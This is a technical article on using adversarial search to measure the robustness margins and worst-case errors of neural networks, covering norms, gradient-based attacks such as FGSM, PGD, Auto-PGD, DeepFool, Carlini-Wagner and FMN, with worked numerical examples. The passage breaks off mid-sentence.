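# Adversarial search as a measure of the robustness margins of neural networks

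## Decision boundaries, margins and worst-case error

Adversarial search uses optimisation to find the inputs or operating conditions on which a trained neural network does worst. Ordinary testing counts a network's errors on a sample of typical inputs. An adversarial search typically starts with an input that the network handles correctly and looks for a small change that makes it fail, or for the most damaging change within a stated limit. The result is either the size of the smallest change found that alters the network's decision or the largest error found within the limit. Engineers use these numbers to judge how much disturbance a network tolerates, and so how large a safety margin to leave between the permitted operating range and the point at which the system would fail.

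For both the margin and the worst-case error, adversarial search gives stronger evidence that a network can fail than that it is robust. Anyone can confirm that a change is harmful by running the network on the altered input, but when a search finds no harmful change, a better search might still have found one.

The subject took its present form in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a different label. The changes they found were tiny. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that on some datasets the human eye could not tell the altered image from the original, and that networks of other designs often misclassified the same altered image. Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards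 agency, traces the idea further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 studies of linear spam filters, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently reaching a similar method in 2013. The vocabulary comes from security, and the literature calls any such search an attack, even when the disturbance is a change of lighting and there is no attacker.

### Scores, boundaries and errors

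A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, computes a raw score (called a logit) for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The score margin, also called the logit margin, is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the classification is correct and negative when it is wrong. The predicted class changes at the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal.

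The robustness margin of an input is its distance from the nearest input that the network gets wrong. Write δ for a change to the input and ‖δ‖ for the size of that change. The definition in *MMA Training* (2018), a paper on enlarging this distance during training, then comes to:

robustness margin of x = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the network misclassifies x + δ

An input that the network already misclassifies has a robustness margin of zero, although usage varies. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines the margin as the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, whatever the true class, so a tester can estimate it on unlabelled data. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a misclassified input a negative margin, equal in size to the smallest change that would correct the prediction. The definitions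 agree for correctly classified inputs, provided that the change is too small to alter the true class.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns that authors use "margin" interchangeably for differences between output scores, distances in the input space and distances inside the network's hidden layers. A score margin is measured in the units of the scores and a robustness margin in the units of the input, and the same input can have a large score margin but a small robustness margin.

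Many networks output a quantity, such as a temperature or a steering angle, and have no decision boundary to cross. For these the natural measure is the worst-case error, the largest error anywhere in a permitted set of changes. If f(x) is the network's output and y the correct value, then:

worst-case error at x = the maximum of |f(x + δ) − y| over every δ in the permitted set

The permitted set may contain small disturbances of the input or a range of operating conditions. In the second case, the correct value often changes with the conditions, so the tester has to compare each output with the correct value for the conditions that produced it.

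### One problem in two forms

Finding a robustness margin means finding the smallest change that causes a wrong decision, while finding a worst-case error means finding the largest error that any change within a fixed range can cause. Each problem can be restated as the other. Suppose the permitted set is a ball around the input, containing every change of size at most ε, the perturbation size. Let m(ε) be the lowest score margin anywhere in the ball. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so m(ε) can only fall or stay level as ε grows, and the robustness margin is the value of ε at which m(ε) first reaches zero. Similarly, when the network outputs a quantity instead of a decision, an engineer who can accept errors below some tolerance can look for the smallest change that pushes the error up to that tolerance.

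An adversarial search usually looks either for a harmful change within a fixed size ε or for the smallest harmful change. A run at a single fixed ε shows at most that some change of that size or less does harm. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), which studies distances to the boundary, therefore uses a search that minimises the change instead of one with a fixed size.

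Everything so far depends on how one measures the size of a change. Three norms dominate:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the input's coordinates.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit of 3 on an image allows every pixel value to move by 3 at once.

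Which norm suits an application, and how large ε should be, depends on the disturbances that the system will meet.

### The linear case

For a classifier whose score margin is a linear function of the input, a short formula gives the robustness margin exactly. Take two input coordinates and the score margin 3x₁ − 4x₂. At the input (3, 1) its value is 9 − 4 = 5, so the classification is correct. The boundary is the line 3x₁ = 4x₂, and the distance to it depends on the norm:

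| Norm | Dual norm of the weights (3, −4) | Distance to the boundary | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (2.4, 1.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (2.29, 1.71) |
| ℓ1 | the larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (3, 2.25) |

The rule behind the table is to divide the score margin by the dual norm of the weights. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines the dual norm as the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1. It is therefore the most that a linear function with weights w can change per unit of input change. Under ℓ∞, a change of size 1 can move both coordinates by 1, so the score margin can fall by 3 + 4 = 7. Under ℓ1, the coordinates share a single unit of change. The score margin falls most, by 4, when the whole unit goes to the coordinate with the heavier weight. Under ℓ2, the most damaging change is perpendicular to the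 decision boundary, and the score margin falls by the ordinary length of the weight vector.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the rule for every ℓp norm with p from 1 to ∞. The distance to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof can be pictured as growing a ball around the input until it first touches the boundary, when its radius equals the distance. For ℓ∞ the ball is a cube that touches at a corner, so the most damaging ℓ∞ change moves every coordinate by the full amount.

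In the second form of the problem, with an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the lowest score margin that any permitted change can produce is 5 − 7ε. This is 1.5 at ε = 0.5, so the decision cannot change, but −0.6 at ε = 0.8, so some permitted change causes an error. The margin reaches zero at ε = 5/7, which matches the ℓ∞ distance in the table. The three distances in the table are equally correct and describe the same classifier at the same input, so a distance of 0.71 under ℓ∞ does not indicate a weaker classifier than a distance of 1.25 under ℓ1.

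*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives the corresponding result for a linear model that outputs a quantity: the largest squared error within a ball of radius ε is (|error at the original input| + ε × dual norm of the weights)². Suppose 3x₁ − 4x₂ is now a prediction, and the correct value at (3, 1) is 4.5. The model predicts 5, so its error is 0.5. If each coordinate may shift by 0.1, the worst-case error is 0.5 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.2, which occurs at (3.1, 0.9). Shifting the first coordinate by about 3% and the second by 10% therefore more than doubles the error, and testing only the original input would not reveal this.

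### Why deep networks have no such formula

The linear rule works because the weights are the same everywhere, which is not true of a deep network. Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the scores in each region are linear functions with that region's own weights. The nearest point of the boundary may be several regions away from the input, where the weights from the input's region no longer apply.

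The linear rule can overestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose a network takes one number x as input and its score margin is the smaller of 100x and 10 − x, so the boundary consists of the points x = 0 and x = 10. At x = 0.2, the score margin is 9.8 and its slope is −1, so the linear rule gives a distance of 9.8 and points towards x = 10. The boundary at x = 0 is only 0.2 away, but the rule misses it because the slope changes at about x = 0.1.

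In the same network, ranking inputs by score margin can make the less robust input look safer. At x = 0.2 the score margin is about 10 and the robustness margin is 0.2. At x = 5 both margins are 5, so the score margin is about half as large but the robustness margin is 25 times as large.

Another reason to distrust large scores is that they depend on scale. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 makes its score margins 100 times larger but doesn't move the boundary. Training alone can have a similar effect. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network of two rectified units trained on just two points, −1 and 1. As training continues, the scores for the correct answers grow without limit. The distance from the boundary to the nearer point can never exceed 1, and its gap from 1 generally shrinks only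 in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps.

If L is the fastest rate at which the score margin can change anywhere, then the robustness margin is at least the score margin divided by L, though L is hard to determine. In the made-up network, L is 100. At x = 0.2, the bound is 0.098 and the true robustness margin is 0.2. At x = 5, the bound is still valid but nearly useless, because it is 0.05 and the true margin is 5.

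In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score margin and the robustness margin agree in networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small colour photographs. They estimated the robustness margin of each of 10,000 test images by searching for the smallest change that altered the network's classification, then compared the ranking of the images by this margin with their ranking by score margin. The two rankings agreed well in most of the networks, with a correlation of up to 0.86, but much less in two networks, both trained with methods designed to enlarge the robustness margin directly. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are enough to show that researchers should check how well the score margin tracks the robustness margin in a given network before substituting one for the other.

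*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) formulates the exact distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point as a system of constraints. Each rectified unit adds two alternatives: either its input is negative and its output is zero, or its input is positive and its output equals its input. With k units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the paper describes the exact problem as typically intractable. It therefore fixes every unit in the state it has at the original input. This confines the search to the linear region around that input, where a linear program quickly finds the nearest misclassified point. Another region may contain a nearer one, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true distance.

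The linear rule holds approximately close to the input. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), the largest increase in a network's loss (the error measure that training minimises) within a small ball of radius ε around the input is ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. Gradient-based searches use this approximation.

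### From one input to a dataset

A robustness margin belongs to a single input, and a network has as many of them as there are inputs. Bastani and colleagues distinguish three measures, all in the ℓ∞ norm:

- Pointwise robustness is the distance from one input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. For a correctly classified input it is the robustness margin.
- Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most ε.
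- Adversarial severity is the average pointwise robustness among those vulnerable inputs alone. The name misleads at first, since a smaller number is worse: it means that smaller changes suffice.

Suppose a network classifies five test inputs correctly and their robustness margins are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.9. At ε = 0.5 the adversarial frequency is 40%, and the severity is 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. The average margin over all five inputs is 1.0, more than half of which comes from the input with a margin of 2.9, and the minimum is 0.1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines the robustness of a classifier as the average, whereas Smorodinsky and colleagues use "robustness margin" for the minimum over a dataset. Readers given a single figure for a whole network should check which of the two it is.

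Bastani and colleagues measured frequency and severity for two networks, with ε set to 20 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.08% accuracy, had a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 steps. A 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, with 91.31% accuracy, was vulnerable on 61.5% of images, and the average change needed to make it misclassify those images was only 2.82 steps. The team then trained this larger network further on the adversarial examples they had found. The frequency fell only slightly, to 59.6%, but the average change needed grew by more than a third, to 3.88 steps.

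These estimates err on the low side, because a search can miss adversarial examples. When Bastani and colleagues ran the older search method of Szegedy and colleagues on the same LeNet with the same ε, it gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32% instead of 7.15%, because it missed most of the adversarial examples that the newer method found. The newer method searches only one linear region and can miss some too, so the true frequency is 7.15% or higher.

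Most later work reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. An input counts towards it exactly when its robustness margin exceeds ε. In the example of five inputs, robust accuracy is 100% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1.5. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises. Bastani and colleagues instead measured the share of inputs with a margin of at most ε, which gives nearly the same curve upside down. The match is inexact because their definition can count a misclassified input as robust if its wrong label is stable, whereas such an input never adds to robust accuracy. A search can overlook harmful changes, so it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

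The curve can also be used to check the claim that the two forms of the problem are equivalent. For each network, Ngnawé and colleagues took the share of correctly classified images whose estimated margin exceeded 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and compared it with the robust accuracy that a separate group of fixed-size searches gave at ε = 8/255. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. With exact methods, it would have been zero. This close agreement suggests that the searches were similarly strong, though both could have missed the same adversarial examples.

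### What a search may see

Searches differ in how much access the tester has to the network. In a white-box search, the tester has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and weights, and can compute how each score changes with each input number. In a black-box search, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or only the predicted label. NIST also recognises intermediate gray-box cases, such as when the tester knows the architecture but not the weights.

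Black-box access is the more realistic assumption about an outside attacker, but white-box access is better suited to measuring margins, because the engineer who built a network usually has full access to it and the goal is to get as close as possible to the true worst case. NIST gives the same reason for studying white-box attacks. In some systems even the owner lacks white-box access, because a simulator or purchased component in the loop returns outputs without derivatives. With either kind of access, the tester has to choose a query budget, the number of passes through the network that the search may use.

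## Searching with gradients

White-box searches usually rely on backpropagation, which training uses to find how the loss changes with each weight by working backwards through the network. Continuing the backward pass to the input gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each input number. Together, these derivatives form the gradient with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so estimating the derivatives by slightly changing one number at a time would take 3,072 extra forward passes. Backpropagation computes them all with one forward and one backward pass.

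Unlike training, which changes the weights to lower the loss, a gradient search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, usually to raise the loss or lower the score margin. The gradient shows which small changes do this most efficiently, but only near the current input. Most searches therefore take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat. Fixed-size searches and searches for the smallest harmful change (here called minimum-distance searches) both work this way.

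### Damage within a fixed size

The simplest gradient search takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for an ℓ∞ limit of ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss at input x for the true class y, ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each positive derivative with +1 and each negative one with −1. The method moves every input number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear score, this is the most damaging change that an ℓ∞ limit permits, so the method is exact for logistic regression, which uses a linear score. One logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose to 99% after FGSM moved each pixel by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

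Many small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, the FGSM step shifts the score by εmn. The effects of a random pattern of +ε and −ε mostly cancel out. With equal weights, the typical shift is εm√n, so on a digit of 784 pixels the FGSM step is about 28 times as effective as random noise of the same size. The same step works on deep networks to the extent that they behave linearly near the input. At ε = 0.25, a deeper digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

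Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest harmful change. It uses only the gradient at the original input, which may be a poor guide once the input has moved by ε. Carlini (2018), in *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, encountered this problem in speech recognition. A single step based on local linearity could not produce audio that the network transcribed as a phrase of his choosing, because such audio lay too far from the original recordings.

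Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

The step size α is usually a fraction of ε. The projection Π replaces any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, it clips each input number to within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53, and a fourth leaves it there. Under ℓ2, the search usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each entry, and the projection shortens any total change longer than ε to length ε. The method is called "descent" although it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

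PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. For example, the score margin of the one-input network in the previous section is the smaller of 100x and 10 − x. At x = 0.2 the margin falls as x rises, so a search that starts there moves right. With ε = 0.3 it stops at x = 0.5, where the margin is still 9.5. The adversarial examples lie to the left, between −0.1 and 0. Testers therefore often run PGD several times from random points in the permitted set and keep the most damaging result. In this network about a third of random starts land to the left of x = 0.1, where following the slope leads to an error. The chance that ten independent starts all miss this region is about 2%.

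Real networks have thousands of input dimensions, so nobody can read off the share of starts that lead to the highest loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and the digit dataset MNIST. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a few restarts find nearly as high a loss as a great many. The team conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might still exist. In the one-input network, a third of the starts lead to such a point, so a search with repeated restarts would miss it only by bad luck. If only one start in a billion led there, 100,000 starts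 would almost certainly miss it.

### Cycles and step sizes

The usual advice is to allow PGD at least 1,000 steps per image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) estimated that one such test on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, needs as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on ImageNet. They found that much of this work is redundant, because PGD often enters a cycle and repeats the same few points until it runs out of steps.

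The cycles come from the fixed step size. Suppose that all input numbers but one have reached their limits and that the loss is highest when the remaining one has moved by 0.37. With steps of 0.25, the search goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5, which overshoots the peak, and then alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 forever. Each plain PGD step depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path. The network has already classified every point on that path correctly, so a tester can stop at the first repeated point without changing the result. To detect repeats, Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each point and compare new points with the stored ones.

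They tested 12 networks trained for robustness, with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 per image. Robust accuracy was identical with and without early stopping, but the saving in steps varied greatly:

| Dataset | Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one network, 90–92% for the others |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% for two networks, about 96% for the other two |

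The baseline in this comparison already stopped as soon as it found an adversarial example, so nearly all the saving came from images on which it found none. For every network, the median successful search took only two or three steps. When Doldo and colleagues used the saved steps for new random starts, the estimate of robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points on any of the seven CIFAR networks they tried. This fits the clustering that Mądry and colleagues had seen.

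Another remedy is to vary the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD so that the tester has to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted set, and then works as follows:

1. It takes a projected gradient step and mixes the result with the direction of the previous move, giving the new step a weight of 0.75 and the old direction 0.25.
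2. At preset checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
3. After each halving it returns to the most damaging point found so far and continues from there.

With a budget of 100 steps, Auto-PGD's checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search explores the permitted set during the long first interval and refines the best point during the later ones. A larger budget lengthens the exploration, so the loss climbs more slowly at first but ends higher. Of 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 to 37, depending on the loss function.

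Doldo and colleagues report the opposite. Plain PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of the seven networks they tested, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. At least one of these results probably reflects how they ran Auto-PGD. For a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 89.69%, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under plain PGD. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tested what appears to be the same network with the same kind of loss. Their search, which like Auto-PGD used momentum and shrinking steps, lowered robust accuracy to 61.60% in only 100 steps.

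### Why the loss matters

A search needs a quantity to increase, and the obvious choice is the loss that trained the network. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The network obtains its probabilities from the scores z by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then:

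∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + the sum of p_i ∇z_i over all other classes i

The first term lowers the true class's score, and the remaining terms raise the scores of the other classes. When the network is confident, every coefficient is close to zero. For example, with two classes and a score margin of 20, both 1 − p_y and the other class's probability are about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does harm only because computers round. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1. Software that evaluates the formula term by term then computes the first term as zero, and the remaining gradient raises the rival's score without lowering the true class's. At a score margin above about 104, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's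 gradients are useless to a search even though adversarial examples exist.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect by dividing all the scores of one CIFAR-10 network by 10, 100 and 1,000. This doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so its true robustness stays the same. With the original scores, almost every entry of the computed gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found few adversarial examples. With smaller scores, the same search found many more.

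Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by using the scores directly. When the search accepts any wrong class, their loss is the score margin with its sign reversed. It contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, and it is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. Croce and Hein divided this loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. Across the same 43 networks, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the score margin and 48.5% with DLR. The choice of loss made little difference on networks trained for ℓ2 robustness.

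Yu and colleagues kept the cross-entropy but rescaled the scores before computing it. They analysed the rounding error relative to the useful part of the gradient, which closes the gap between the two highest scores. While the classification is still correct, this part is proportional to c(1 − p), where c is the scaling factor and p is the true class's probability after scaling. A large c drives 1 − p towards zero, and a small c shrinks the product, so the best value lies in between. With two classes, the product is largest when the scaled scores differ by about 1.28. For an original gap of 20, this scaling makes the useful part of the gradient nearly seven million times larger. An earlier version of the method always scaled the gap between the two highest scores to 1. The 2025 version recalculates the best factor at every step, with separate formulas for targeted searches and for inputs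 that the network already misclassifies.

Their results for three CIFAR-10 networks, at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, show how much the choice of loss can matter and where rescaling stops helping. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a larger ensemble of searches that took at least 4,900 steps. The searches in the other columns took 100 steps each.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Score margin | Rescaled cross-entropy | Ensemble |
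|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits | 91.10% | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | 83.28% | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Changes of this size make the second network misclassify about half of the images it normally gets right, but a tester who relied on plain cross-entropy would have concluded that it was almost immune to them. The third network was trained with the method for enlarging robustness margins in *MMA Training*. Rescaling barely helps there, and the ensemble's figure is seven points lower, so the searches must be failing for some reason other than rounding.

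In this ℓ∞ comparison, the score margin gave a tighter estimate than plain cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks but on none of the five MNIST networks. Rescaling with a fixed factor provides most of the benefit of rescaling. Recalculating the factor gained at most 0.2 percentage points on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, and the fixed factor did slightly better on both ImageNet networks.

### The shortest way to the boundary

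A fixed-size search has to run again for every new ε. A minimum-distance search returns a distance for each input, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) points out that these distances give the robust accuracy at every ε from a single run.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed, applies the exact rule for linear classifiers over and over. Write s(x) for the score margin. At each step the method pretends that s is linear, with the slope it has at the current point, and jumps to the nearest point where this linear version equals zero. Under ℓ2 the update is:

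x_(i+1) = x_i − s(x_i) ∇s(x_i) / ‖∇s(x_i)‖²

Take the score margin s(x) = x₁² + x₂ − 1 and start at (1.5, 1). The score margin there is 2.25 + 1 − 1 = 2.25. Its gradient is (2x₁, 1) = (3, 1), whose squared length is 10, so the first step is −0.225 × (3, 1) and leads to (0.825, 0.775). Had the score margin been linear, this would be a boundary point. It is curved, and 0.456 of the margin remains, so the method repeats the calculation with the new slope:

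| Point | Score margin | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1.5, 1) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Step 1: (0.825, 0.775) | 0.456 | 0.712 |
| Step 2: (0.623, 0.653) | 0.041 | 0.943 |
| Step 3: (0.603, 0.637) | 0.0004 | 0.968 |
| True nearest boundary point: (0.728, 0.470) | 0 | 0.936 |

After three steps, DeepFool has practically reached the boundary, but at a point 3% further from the original input than the nearest boundary point. The shortest line from the input to the boundary must meet the boundary at a right angle, and the line to DeepFool's endpoint does not. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the linearised boundary, without checking whether another boundary point is closer to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

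The last point in the example is still classified correctly, but only barely. To cross the decision boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which gives a score margin of −0.028 at a distance of 0.987. Even with this overshoot, the estimate is only about 5% too large.

That small excess can still change the result of a robustness test. Suppose we test whether the classification at (1.5, 1) withstands every ℓ2 change of size 0.95. DeepFool's distance of 0.968 suggests that it does. A single gradient step of length 0.95 also fails to change the classification, leaving a score margin of 0.058. PGD with steps of length 0.5 finds an adversarial example at exactly 0.95 on its third step, when it reaches (0.661, 0.555) and the score margin is −0.009. Because projection keeps PGD at this distance, it can move along the edge of the permitted set towards the direction that lowers the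 score margin most.

In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, their method, DeepFool, found much smaller changes than FGSM did. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average change was 0.27% of the length of the image vector, compared with 3.5% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it measures length in ℓ2, while FGSM is designed for ℓ∞ and changes every pixel by the same amount. DeepFool's changes were slightly smaller than those found by the older method of Szegedy and colleagues, which also minimises ℓ2 length. On a small digit classifier, DeepFool took 0.11 seconds, while the older method took more than four.

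### Trading size against damage

Szegedy and colleagues had turned the problem into a trade-off by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss. Carlini and Wagner kept this idea and replaced the loss. In a basic ℓ2 version that accepts any wrong class, the search uses gradient descent to find the change δ that minimises:

‖δ‖² + c · max(s(x + δ), 0)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises a positive score margin. Once the network makes a mistake, the second term is zero and only the size of the change is penalised. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms.

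In the example above, c = 0.5 is too low. The minimum lies at (1, 0.75), where the score margin is still 0.75, because moving further would increase the size term by more than it would reduce the weighted score margin. Raising c moves the minimum towards the boundary, and for c ≈ 1.06 and above it lies at (0.728, 0.470), the true nearest boundary point, which DeepFool did not find. The size term always measures distance from the original input, so it keeps the search away from needlessly distant parts of the boundary. Requiring a slightly negative score margin instead of zero moves the search just across the boundary.

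The right value of c differs from input to input, so the search has to try several, for example by repeatedly halving an interval between a value that fails and one that works. In experiments Carlini reports, the search rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes than necessary. Although a large c would in principle have done no harm in the two-input example, in practice it lets the score term dominate the gradient, and descent with a limited number of steps then has trouble also reducing the size of the change.

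Carlini and Wagner built their searches to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier searches from 95% to 0.5%. The new searches found adversarial examples for every image they tried. They take a lot of computing time because each value of c requires a new descent of many steps.

### A radius that grows and shrinks

Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), the algorithm of Pintor and colleagues, avoids the constant c by running something like PGD inside a ball whose radius ε changes at every step. It first adjusts the radius:

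- Until it has found an adversarial example, it sets ε to the size of the current change plus s/‖∇s‖, the linear estimate of the remaining distance. The length in the denominator is the dual norm.
- If the current point is adversarial, it shrinks ε by a small fraction γ, or to the size of the smallest harmful change so far if that is lower.
- If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, it enlarges ε by the fraction γ.

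The search then takes a gradient step that lowers the score margin, projects the result onto the ball of radius ε, and clips it to valid input values. Both γ and the step length decrease over the run so the radius settles.

In the two-input example, with steps of length 1, the radius starts at 0.712, which is DeepFool's first estimate. It grows to 0.948 and then to 0.951, where the search finds an adversarial example at (0.693, 0.497). This example is already closer than DeepFool's endpoint. If γ is 5%, the next radius is 0.903, which is too small to contain any error, so the search fails and the radius grows again. As γ shrinks, the radius approaches the true distance of 0.936.

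The same procedure works for several norms, because only the projection and the dual norm differ. DDN, an earlier algorithm of this kind, rescaled every perturbation to length exactly ε, which suits ℓ2 but hampers the search under other norms. FMN leaves perturbations shorter than ε unchanged. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, describes a variant that starts with an infinite radius ε to allow exploration before any limit applies.

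Other minimum-distance searches first find a point on the boundary and then move along it towards the original input. Pintor and colleagues note that these searches need few steps, but that each step involves solving a fairly computationally demanding optimisation problem. No method is best on every input, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend running several and keeping the shortest distance found for each input. Running more searches cannot worsen the estimate, because every distance found is an upper bound on the robustness margin.

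### Targeted runs

An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, while a targeted one steers towards a particular class t. With cross-entropy, the change to the algorithm is small. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out, the targeted form of FGSM is:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

The target class t replaces the true class y, and the plus sign becomes a minus sign because the search now minimizes the loss for t.

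Targeted runs are useful for measuring ordinary robustness margins as well as for testing one specific confusion. An untargeted search on the score margin heads for the rival class with the highest score, but another rival's boundary may be nearer. For example, rival A might trail the true class by 1, with the gap closing by 2 per unit of distance, while rival B trails by 4, with the gap closing by 10 per unit. If these rates hold, A's boundary is 0.5 away and B's is 0.4 away. An untargeted search starts towards A and may keep going that way, whereas a run aimed at B finds the shorter route. DeepFool divides each rival's gap by the rate at which it closes and steps towards the class with the smallest result, but its estimates rely on the local slope.

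Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted search as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted search on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They report the distance to the easiest target, the distance to the hardest and the average distance for a random target. Only the first, which they call the "best case" because it is best for the attacker, estimates the robustness margin. Scionis and colleagues use the target only to guide the search and count any misclassification found along the way, even if it is not the intended one.

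Targeting every wrong class takes nine runs per image on a ten-class problem, but would take 999 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of these targets at random, so their search could miss the easiest one. A tester can instead target the few classes with the highest scores, but the nearest boundary may belong to another class, as with rival B.

### The largest error of a network that outputs a quantity

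PGD does not depend on classes. Croce and Hein write it as a general method for maximising any function over a permitted set, so a tester can replace the classification loss with the error itself. If f(x) is the network's output and y is the correct value, the gradient of |f(x) − y| is ∇f(x) when the output is too high and −∇f(x) when it is too low. Under an ℓ∞ limit the search becomes:

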